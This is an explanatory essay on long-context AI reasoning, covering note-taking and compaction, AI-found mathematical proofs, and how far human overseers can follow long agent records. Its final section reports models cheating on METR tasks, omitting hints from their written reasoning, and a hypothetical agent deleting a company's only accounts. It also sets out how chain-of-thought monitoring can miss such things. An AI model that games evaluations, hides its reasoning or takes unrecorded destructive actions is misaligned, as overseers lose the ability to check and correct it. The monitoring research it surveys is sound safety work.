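| Answering questions from 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0% | 70.5% | 91.3% | 92% |
| Questions about a code base | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24% | 58% | 62% | 58% |
| Oolong | 131,000 | 44% | 46% | 56% | 58% |
| Oolong-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 58% | 76% |

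GPT-5 scored zero on the first task because the documents didn't fit in its context window. The last row is more surprising, because 32,000 tokens fit easily. In Oolong-Pairs, the model has to list, for example, all pairs of users who have each asked at least one question about a number or a place. The recursive system still scored about 50% with a million tokens, according to *Context As An External Variable*, a summary of the research.

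These results are good evidence that search and code can make up for a model's weakness with long inputs, but weaker evidence that the system can relate distant parts of a text. In the example about numbers and places, a model can label each user's questions separately and a short program can then list the pairs, so the model never has to consider two users together. The program also makes it easier to write out a very long list, which may be part of why GPT-5 failed.

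Recursion may matter less than the name suggests. The system still scored 43.9% on Oolong-Pairs without calling other models. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) attributes most of the gains on long inputs to handling the text through code. Extra levels of recursion helped GPT-5 on the pairs task, but in *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), deeper recursion made DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 much worse because they made so many redundant calls. Plain search didn't need even one level of recursion. The coding agent OpenCode scored 94% on the questions about 1,000 documents when it could keep them in a file, but only 4.8% on Oolong-Pairs.

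GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models read long inputs far better, so the gap with direct reading is probably smaller now.

Splitting a problem can also make results worse. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 problems whose parts depend on each other. When the recursive system had to work out how to divide them itself, its score rose from 53.6% to 86.7% on logic problems but fell from 26% to 5.6% on mathematics. With hints about how to divide them, it scored 99% on logic and 32% on mathematics. The model therefore needed to know how to divide the problems, in addition to having good notes and tools.

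### How fast notes have to be

People rarely check their notes before every thought, because it would take too long. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, argue that speed is what separates a working memory from a reference book. If an agent takes $r$ seconds for each step of reasoning and $c$ seconds for each look-up, and look-ups may take up a share $\beta$ of its total time, then it can afford

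$$f = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

look-ups per step. Khan and Lipizzi set $\beta$ at 10% and $r$ at one second. A store that runs inside the agent's own program, with a small search model on the same machine, answers in about 0.12 milliseconds, so the agent can afford about 950 look-ups per step. If both the store and the search model are on a network, a look-up takes about 312 milliseconds and the agent can afford one every three steps. A person who needs five seconds to find a page in a notebook could afford one every 45 steps. Khan and Lipizzi accordingly class a paper notebook as long-term memory.

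In one experiment, an agent could check before each of 12 actions whether it was repeating an earlier one, but it had only a fixed amount of time for checking. When look-ups were fast, it never repeated an action. With a look-up delay of 15 milliseconds it repeated about 1.5 actions on average, and with 110 milliseconds it repeated 7.2. The longest delay left no time for a single look-up, so this result follows largely from the time limit.

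Another experiment tested whether the store could replace lost context. Khan and Lipizzi had four models help plan a trip and kept the context so short that five important facts dropped out of it. The models recalled none of these facts without the store and between 3.6 and 4.8 on average with it. Every fact they missed was still in the store, but they had saved up to 17 items, including duplicates, and searched only once, retrieving just eight. When the software blocked duplicates, recall rose to between 4.8 and 5.

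Recalling five facts is an easy test, and models that repeated the facts in every reply recalled all five, though in 25-turn conversations this used more resources than the store. Models using the store missed some facts. It gave them fast access, but they still had to search it and retrieve the right items. The store also only returned facts and did not help combine them.

### What a summary leaves out

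Agents that work for hours produce more text than their context windows can hold. Most use compaction, which replaces earlier context with a shorter summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine. Agents often compact well before the window is full because models get worse as their contexts grow. Even a model with a million-token window therefore spends much of a long job working from summaries.

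In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse an agent performs when it has to continue from a summary of its earlier work. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had completed in all three attempts and stopped each one partway through. One of 12 models then compressed the history to a tenth of its length, and the original agent carried on from the summary. It completed only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5. The test was severe because the agent got only as many further actions as the earlier successful attempt had needed, so it had little time to recover lost information.

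The later the interruption, the more the agent depended on where its progress was stored:

| Point of compaction | Web research completed | Programming completed |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 52.9% | 64% |
| Halfway | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters | 34.6% | 86.1% |

A programming agent's progress is mostly in the code it has already changed, which it can reread. Three quarters of the way through, the agent could finish 71.9% of programming tasks without a summary. A research agent's progress is mostly the clues and rejected leads in its context, so the summary has to preserve all of them. When a summary left out something essential, the agent often repeated work it had already done. Summaries could also present a guess as an established fact, and agents then tended to stop too early with a wrong answer.

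Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found less damage in long programming and research projects where the agents' work was saved in files. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, although GPT-5.4 compacted many more times at the lower limit. As far as the scores could show, external memory worked well here.

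The summaries were much worse at preserving rules. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program and were told not to copy the original, use the internet, or derive their version from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Each summary was based on the one before, so later summaries could not restore a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.5 rules, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

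Salle and colleagues saw the same pattern in 44 sessions between coding agents and real users. Summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its files, but a user's instruction from three hours ago not to touch the payment code may exist only in the conversation.

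Salle and colleagues saved the full context to a file and told the agent where to find it. Scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one set of tasks. An agent has little reason to search the file when nothing in its current context indicates that information is missing.

### Two harmless facts on distant pages

Imagine a 3,000-page file about a disputed contract. On page 212, a maintenance log records that the lift in the north building was out of service from May 3 to May 9. On page 2,640, a courier describes taking that lift to the fifth floor on May 6 to deliver the contract. The courier's account can't be right, and the case may depend on it.

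Neither page looks important by itself. A summary of the maintenance log would probably leave out the lift, because the dispute is about a contract. A summary of the courier's statement would include the contract's arrival on May 6 but not how the courier got upstairs. An agent working from the two summaries would see no sign of a problem. Dividing the file among several readers fails in the same way, because the reader of page 212 has no reason to report the repairs and the reader of page 2,640 has no reason to ask about them.

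Careful rereading can get around this, but it takes much more reading. Suppose the file is a million tokens long and a reader can notice any conflict within 50,000 tokens, or about 150 pages. To compare every page with every other, the reader can cut the file into 40 equal parts and read them two at a time. That takes 780 pairings, or 39 million tokens of reading. At 250 words a minute, a person would need almost 2,000 hours, or about a working year, and few people could notice every conflict in 150 pages. A reader who could handle 100,000 tokens at a time would read about half as much, and one who could handle the whole file would read it once.

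Investigators can do better by writing a card for every event, with its date and place, and sorting the cards. The cards for the repairs and the courier's journey then end up next to each other, under the north building in early May. Sorting replaces a search through hundreds of millions of pairs of sentences, and it works well in a small workspace. Software can do much the same with an index, and an AI agent could use either method.

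But the cards work only if the two facts share a heading that someone thought to use. If the courier said only "I was back in my van two minutes later", the speed of the delivery would conflict with the five flights of stairs, but nobody would make a card linking the two unless they already suspected something. Chase and Ericsson found the same limit in trained memory, which works only when people can anticipate what they will need. People with notes and models with notes should therefore miss many of the same contradictions, although a person may know from experience which small details tend to matter.

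A model with the whole file in its context window has an advantage here, because both sentences are still available word for word when it reads the second one. It may still miss the conflict. GPT-5 got almost nothing right on Oolong-Pairs, even though all of the text was in its context. A contradiction that takes three statements to reveal should be harder, since attention compares tokens only in pairs. A fair test would hide such contradictions in real case files, then compare a model's direct reading with the work of people who had several weeks to use cards and search software.

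The advantage also lasts only as long as the file stays in the context window. If an agent has to compact its context partway through the case, it will probably drop the lift repairs for the same reason a human note-taker would.

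## Whether people can understand what long machine reasoning produces

A model that found the contradiction about the broken lift could explain it in two sentences, however many pages it had read first. Other results may be much harder to explain. Intelligibility, the last of the four possible differences between people and models, depends on whether people can turn a machine's result into chunks they can learn. Chess has an example of each outcome.

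### Perfect moves and teachable concepts

An endgame tablebase gives the result of perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it by starting from every possible checkmate and working backwards, one move at a time. Some of the forced wins take hundreds of moves, and strong players see little pattern in them. They can look up the best move at any point but can't learn the win as a plan, because they find no subgoals to remember. The huge table of shortest solutions to the Rubik's cube has the same drawback.

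AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess by playing against itself, was easier to learn from. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract chess concepts from it and chose positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts and got better at solving these positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people didn't have, but that this knowledge is "not beyond human grasp".

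The experiment had only four players, too few to show how much of their improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with similar puzzles. It also covered only the concepts that the researchers managed to extract, and AlphaZero may use others that nobody can isolate. Still, the players learned from a superhuman system that had never studied a game played by humans.

### Search, proof and explanation

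People often confuse three lengths when they talk about long machine reasoning. The first is the length of the search, which is everything the machine tries, including dead ends. The second is the length of the proof, which is the steps that establish the result. The third is the length of the explanation a competent person needs to see why the result is true.

Someone who has forgotten the code to a four-digit lock may need 10,000 attempts to find it, but can prove the code is right just by opening the lock. There may be no explanation for why that code is the right one, unless the owner chose a meaningful number such as a birthday.

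The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure the length of an explanation in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues. Imagine giving an expert the shortest set of hints from which they could reconstruct the proof. If the hints take $k$ bits and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty of the proof is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

The first term is $2^k$ because an expert without the hints could try every possible set of that length. A 10-bit hint saves about a thousand attempts, and a 30-bit hint about a billion. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more. "Look for a counterexample" is worth more than four bits to an expert who is 95% sure that the conjecture is true, although it seems to be worth only one because the only alternative is to look for a proof.

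This measure also shows what is wrong with a tablebase as an explanation. An explanation has to be short and quick to use. The hint "Work backwards from every checkmate" is very short and determines every move, but no person could finish the calculation.

### A disproof that experts could rewrite

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if it is scaled correctly. Away from the edges, each point has 12 others at a distance of 5 grid spacings, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes all those distances 1. Erdős chose distances that can be made in many more ways, and believed that no arrangement could do much better.

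In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found better arrangements, with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is a positive constant that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. In the version that Alon and colleagues wrote, $\varepsilon$ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Erdős's conjecture ruled out any positive constant.

The nine mathematicians verified the proof and condensed it to a few pages. The main idea starts from writing each grid point as a number $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model generalized Erdős's grid by keeping the size of the numbers fixed and moving to ever more complicated number systems of this kind. Will Sawin shows that the natural generalization, taking more and more points from one such system, gains nothing whichever system one picks.

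Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, wrote that it "did not take long" to be convinced. According to Victor Wang, a reader needs only a first or second graduate course in algebraic number theory to follow the condensed version. Sawin found a simpler way to complete the argument, and in hindsight the mathematicians thought part of the model's reasoning was unnecessarily subtle. They could not tell why the model had made one technical choice, although its chain of thought included a remark about avoiding "nuisances".

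Gowers thinks the hints for this proof would be fairly short. The first would be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalize the best known construction. Sawin added a third, to use number systems of increasing complexity, but doubted that it would make the rest of the proof routine.

The mathematicians disagreed somewhat about what the model did that people couldn't. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. Nobody had a reason to assemble them, because most people thought the conjecture was true. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and failed. He had thought of making the number systems more complex, but found it hard to work through so many interacting choices without losing the guiding intuition. He suggests that AI systems may be able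 to work through such choices for longer "without getting overwhelmed".

Tsimerman's account comes closest of the nine to Bostrom's claim about working memory. But it concerns how the model found the proof, and Tsimerman had no trouble understanding the finished argument.

### Short proofs, with and without reasons

The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Suppose such a formula never sends two neighboring points to the same place. The conjecture says that it never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample with three numbers:

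$$\begin{aligned} F_1 &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{aligned}$$

Anyone can confirm by substitution that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). A short calculation with derivatives confirms that neighboring points always stay apart. The result appeared on a Sunday afternoon, and Fortune (2026) reports that it had been verified before the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked it with a proof assistant that day, as described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

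The check doesn't show where the formula came from. More than a thousand unwanted terms have to cancel, which the mathematician Terence Tao called "a massive miracle". A day after the first checks, he published an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new.

It starts with multiplying polynomials. The cubic $(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which bracket stands alone. A formula that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one therefore gives the same cubic for three different pairs. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so if the linear factor's root differs from the quadratic's roots, we can still tell which root belongs to which factor. Neighboring pairs therefore give different products, even though distant pairs can give the same one.

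These two facts provide most of the counterexample. The remaining step is to show that a suitable collection of pairs is ordinary three-dimensional space in unusual coordinates. Tao verified this by calculation but had no "completely satisfactory" geometric reason for it. He had reduced a thousand coincidences to about one, which is a good example of partial understanding. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach and explains less. It accounts for the kinds of terms in the formula but not for their coefficients.

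The counterexample to the invariant subspace conjecture is also short, at five pages. The conjecture says that every operation in a large class on infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself, as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a paper by Claude with an operation that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument, and a formal version had passed computer checks, but the paper is too recent to judge how well other mathematicians understand it.

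Short proofs aren't always reliable. *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* (Brownlowe, 2023) describes a 13-page paper by Per Enflo that claimed to settle the same problem. Enflo had reached the opposite answer, so the counterexample means that his proof was wrong.

### Seventeen million lines

The hardest case for people so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and looked forward to work that would explain its ideas.

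The search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16, according to the timeline in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it. For at least a few days, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true, but probably nobody could fully explain why.

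Much of the length was unnecessary. On November 25, a group at Anthropic and Claude posted two rewritten versions, which Rubinstein (2026) lists in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone who read one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need very different amounts of time for the three:

| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | About 12 years |
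| Readable edition | 300,000 | About 10 weeks |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | Less than 3 weeks |

The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof isn't the easiest to understand. A person could read every line and still not understand the argument, just as they could read every move of a tablebase win without finding a plan.

People can understand a proof even when its Lean formalization is huge. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians have understood a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, but Lean requires every detail, including background that an expert would take for granted.

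Mathematicians began to work out the structure of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis almost as soon as it was announced. The hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three parts. The first puts a limit on certain sums over the prime numbers. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would eventually push those sums past the limit. The third uses a symmetry of the function to rule out zeros to the left.

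A number theorist can learn this outline quickly because the second and third parts use familiar methods. The first part is the difficult one. For sums over numbers up to $x$, it uses a chain of about $\sqrt{x}$ operations called theta lifts, or about a thousand when $x$ is a million. For now, most mathematicians have to treat this part as a single chunk that they can use but not take apart.

Rubinstein's own guide to the proof shows how far people had got in understanding it. He posted a 164-page draft on November 21, written with the help of three AI systems, and expanded it to 265 pages by the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main limit on sums over primes, but reduces that limit to thirteen further statements that it doesn't prove outright. By December 1, the number theorist Jack Thorne was lecturing on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according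 to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it will take years to distill the proof's ideas. Alpöge expects the argument to become far simpler, "likely immediately". The rewritten versions support Alpöge on the length of the proof, but not yet on the length of the explanation. An earlier result is mildly encouraging. In August 2026, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%, and Anthropic reported that two of its mathematicians had condensed that proof into a note for experts.

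People also produce proofs that take a long time to understand. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who wrote it without AI. Torres notes that another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft.

### Understanding the wrong proof

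People can also understand a written argument that differs from the one the computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof the computer checked didn't match the accompanying written proof. Someone reading the written proof might learn something useful, but not why the result passed the check.

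For this problem, an explanation may be worth more than the answer. In September 2026, Tao pointed out that solving it would do little for weather forecasting, since engineers and scientists already know how well their simulations work. Mathematicians hoped trying to solve it would produce ideas for the next set of problems. Tao worried that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of such ideas.

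At least one related case has gone better. When Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved a result about similar equations with substantial help from AI, Buckmaster was able to explain some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone. By November, they and Matei Coiculescu had a readable proof of a stronger result. Tao ranked this proof the most "digested" of three AI-assisted results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came second because its strategy was clear but it still needed to be written up properly, and the Riemann proof came last.

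So far, the mathematics of 2026 looks more like AlphaZero's concepts than like a tablebase. But people posed all these problems, and the results build on human mathematics. Long machine reasoning might be harder to explain in a field where people and machines share fewer concepts.

### What the context window contributed

None of these cases separates the effect of the context window from the effects of training, repeated sampling, tools or teams of agents. Training probably mattered a great deal. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A model learns that material in training. In the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Thomas Bloom similarly attributes the unit distance disproof to great patience and a familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

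Repeated attempts also help. Litt notes that AI's best independent mathematics came from working through lists of problems and solving some of them. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. Zador is not a mathematician, and Alpöge's guidance makes the comparison imperfect. Still, a long search doesn't need a large working memory if the machine can try one path at a time.

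The size of the Riemann proof is evidence that the context window was too small to hold it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the true figure was about 60,000. At 400 words a page, that is 24 million words, or about 32 million tokens. Unless Anthropic's internal model has a far larger window than its public ones, it could not have held the whole proof in context and must have worked on one part at a time, keeping the rest in files, as a person would.

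A proper test would train several versions of one model that differ only in context window length, such as 30,000, 250,000 and a million tokens. Each version would get the same new problems, the same tools and the same total number of tokens, and could keep notes. If the versions with longer windows solved more problems, the window would be the likely reason. Shortening an existing model's window, as in the potion game, would be easier but less informative.

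To test whether people can understand the proofs, researchers could then give them to experts without revealing which version wrote them. After studying a proof for a fixed number of hours, each expert would have to reconstruct its main step or adapt the argument to a related problem. Researchers could include human proofs of about the same length and difficulty to estimate how much of any trouble comes from the mathematics itself. If experts learned less from the long-window models' proofs than from the others, that would be the first direct evidence that a larger context produces results that people find harder to understand.

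## How much of a model's long reasoning a human overseer can follow

Mathematicians can spend months on a proof that a computer has already checked, but someone overseeing an AI agent usually has less time and no such check. Suppose an agent has spent a day rewriting a company's billing software, and a manager has to decide by tomorrow whether to use it. The manager could check the work by reading the agent's complete record of its reasoning, the commands it ran and the files it changed, but may not have time.

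### Fifty-two hours per million tokens

Adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, as Brysbaert (2024) estimates in *How many words do we read per minute?* from 190 studies with 18,573 participants. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, so reading them takes

$$\frac{750{,}000}{238} \approx 3{,}150 \text{ minutes}$$

or about 52 hours. (Google's count of 700,000 words for a full window would make it 49.) Someone who can read attentively for six hours a day would need almost nine days.

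A person reads about five tokens a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is about 20 times as fast, so a person needs about 20 hours to read what it writes in one.

Checking the reasoning takes longer than reading it. A million tokens contain 37,500 sentences if the sentences average 20 words. A reader who stops for 30 seconds to check one sentence in ten adds about 31 hours to the reading time, and 30 seconds is a short time to check a line of code or a step in a proof.

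### What a week of work leaves behind

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon is not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

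The figures for recent models have grown quickly and become less certain. In the table, the Claude figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | On tasks of about this length, it always succeeds on a third, always fails on a third and varies on the rest |
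| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | The longest that METR had measured by January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11, 71 or over 270 hours | The answer depends on whether METR counts cheating as failure, ignores those runs or counts it as success |

METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable on these tests because only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. It therefore added longer tasks for its November update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

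The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time hardly changed. With an error of that size, a figure of 40 hours, or one working week, could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

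Agents also do much worse on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which Naam puts at 33 and 41 times shorter than METR's trend would suggest for the same models. But when an agent fails, someone may still have to read a lot of its record to find that out.

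These figures don't show how many tokens an agent writes, so estimating the length of its record takes some guesswork. If the agent is $k$ times faster than a person, spends a share $w$ of its time writing, and writes $s$ tokens a second, while a person reads $r$ tokens a second, then

$$\frac{\text{time to read the record}}{\text{time to do the task by hand}} = \frac{w\,s}{k\,r}$$

Suppose an agent works five times as fast as a person and spends half its time writing, at 100 tokens a second. On a task that would take a person 40 hours, it would write 1.44 million tokens. A human overseer would need 76 hours to read them, almost twice as long as doing the task by hand. If the agent spent only a tenth of its time writing, the reading would take 15 hours. Neither figure includes the time needed to read the files and program output that the agent used.

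If these assumptions stayed the same and task lengths kept doubling every 3.6 months, the reading time would grow tenfold in a year. Adding readers would only partly help, because long tasks are hard to divide. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like fixing a complex program, where each repair reveals a new problem. A reader who started on the fourth day of such a record wouldn't understand the latest problem without knowing what the agent had already tried.

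METR has this problem too. One of its evaluations involves about a thousand runs, and even at only 50,000 tokens per run, reading them all would take about 2,600 hours. METR uses language models, keyword searches and some manual work to flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people then check the flagged runs. Missing runs with cheating could matter a great deal, as the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

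### Reasoning that is already text

An expert's working memory is hard to inspect. To work out how SF remembered digits, Chase and Ericsson had to ask him what he had been thinking, interrupt him at random points and time his answers. A model's chain of thought is already text, so anyone with access can search, copy and reread it.

If a model does much of its reasoning in ordinary language, people can check that reasoning for mistakes and bad intentions before they act on the result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) set out this hopeful view of oversight in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but they call the opportunity "fragile". The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

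Long tasks should make a model's reasoning easier to oversee, because a transformer can do only a limited number of steps before it has to write something down, so a hard enough problem forces it to use the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that when a model needs written reasoning to do well, that reasoning tends to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

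*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. An agent's note that "the March invoices don't match the bank statement, so I'll check for duplicates" is legible. If the agent then deletes 40 invoices without writing down which ones were duplicates, the written reasoning has poor coverage.

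Emmons and colleagues had a language model rate chains of thought from several leading models on difficult tests, and found that the models were highly monitorable by default. They say this measures ordinary behavior, not what happens when a model tries to hide something. Neither measure accounts for reading time, so a chain of thought could get full marks on both and still take 52 hours to read.

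Another way to measure legibility is to test whether the text helps a weaker reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests on 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models, covering questions from mathematics, science and the LSAT, a law school admission test. The researchers gave weaker models longer and longer opening parts of each chain and recorded how often they then got the right answer. If a weaker model can finish the problem after reading half of the explanation, the explanation has probably made the problem easier. The best open models did relatively poorly on this measure.

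Training may explain this result. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, so training doesn't directly reward reasoning that others can follow. A weak model might also struggle with text that a human expert would find clear.

### What the text leaves out

A chain of thought contains only what the model writes. When a model connects a fact on page 40 to another on page 2,000, attention combines them in the residual stream, and the reader may see only the conclusion. As models do more of their reasoning this way, readers can miss more of it. GPT-6 Astra can probably do four or five lookups without writing any of them down. An agent that writes "this folder is safe to delete" may have worked that out from facts it never mentions.

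*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways that reading a chain of thought can fail. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a company's accounts. The agent may never have written anything about whether other copies existed. It may have recorded this in a shorthand that nobody else understands. Or it may have stated plainly that this was the only copy, and the reader missed it or drew the wrong conclusion. The paper treats missing information as the most pressing problem, because careful reading can't recover what isn't there. In a record of a million tokens, though, failure may be just as likely to come from a tired reader missing a plain statement.

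Researchers have often tested whether a model's written reasoning leaves out information by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. Du and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October 2026, reports that training models specifically to write informative chains of thought made them easier to monitor in a range of settings and made their reasoning more faithful. These gains might not last through further training, or as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

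Companies also often show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text. A 2,000-word summary of a million tokens takes eight minutes to read, but it omits more than 99% of the words, and the person or model writing it has to guess what the reader will need. Salle and colleagues found that the summaries agents write for themselves often lose users' instructions. Summaries for people might do better, but they may also leave out details that seem minor and later prove important, such as a note that the folder an agent goes on to delete holds the only copy of the accounts.

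### Which steps mattered

Even with the complete text, a reader has to know where to look. Du and colleagues measured how much each step in a chain of thought affected the answer. They stopped the model at a given step $a$, had it finish the problem 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then compared this with the same figure from just before the step:

$$A = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text including } a) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before } a)$$

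In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two remarks about a possible error. They looked equally important to a reader, but the first did not change the probability of the final answer. The second led the model to find a wrong sign in the position of one point, and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues tested small Qwen3 models, mostly on 180 mathematics problems. With its reasoning mode on, a model wrote hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand, instead of dozens. A much smaller share of those steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points than with the mode off. Length may not be the only reason, since the reasoning mode may have changed other things too. Du and colleagues left out chains of more than 600 steps because measuring them took too much computation, so it isn't clear whether the share keeps falling in longer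 texts.

A step can be necessary even if it doesn't change the probability of the answer. Someone adding up a long column of numbers is almost certain to get the right total, so no single line changes the odds much, but they still need the lines to reach it. Du and colleagues' measure finds places where the answer was still uncertain, but it doesn't identify every step a checker needs.

Language models that judged the steps by reading them did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best possible score. Additional training helped a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right. This is encouraging for finding errors, but an overseer usually doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong.

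People have done badly on a similar test. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people reasoning that two open models wrote about grade-school mathematics. For each of the 50 questions, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a marked sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

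One question was about James, who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The marked sentence, which said that each sprint is 60 meters, depended on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model went on to plan what to find first instead. A reader would more naturally guess that the marked sentence depended on an earlier one that repeated the facts of the problem. Removing that one made no difference, probably because the model could still read the distance in the question.

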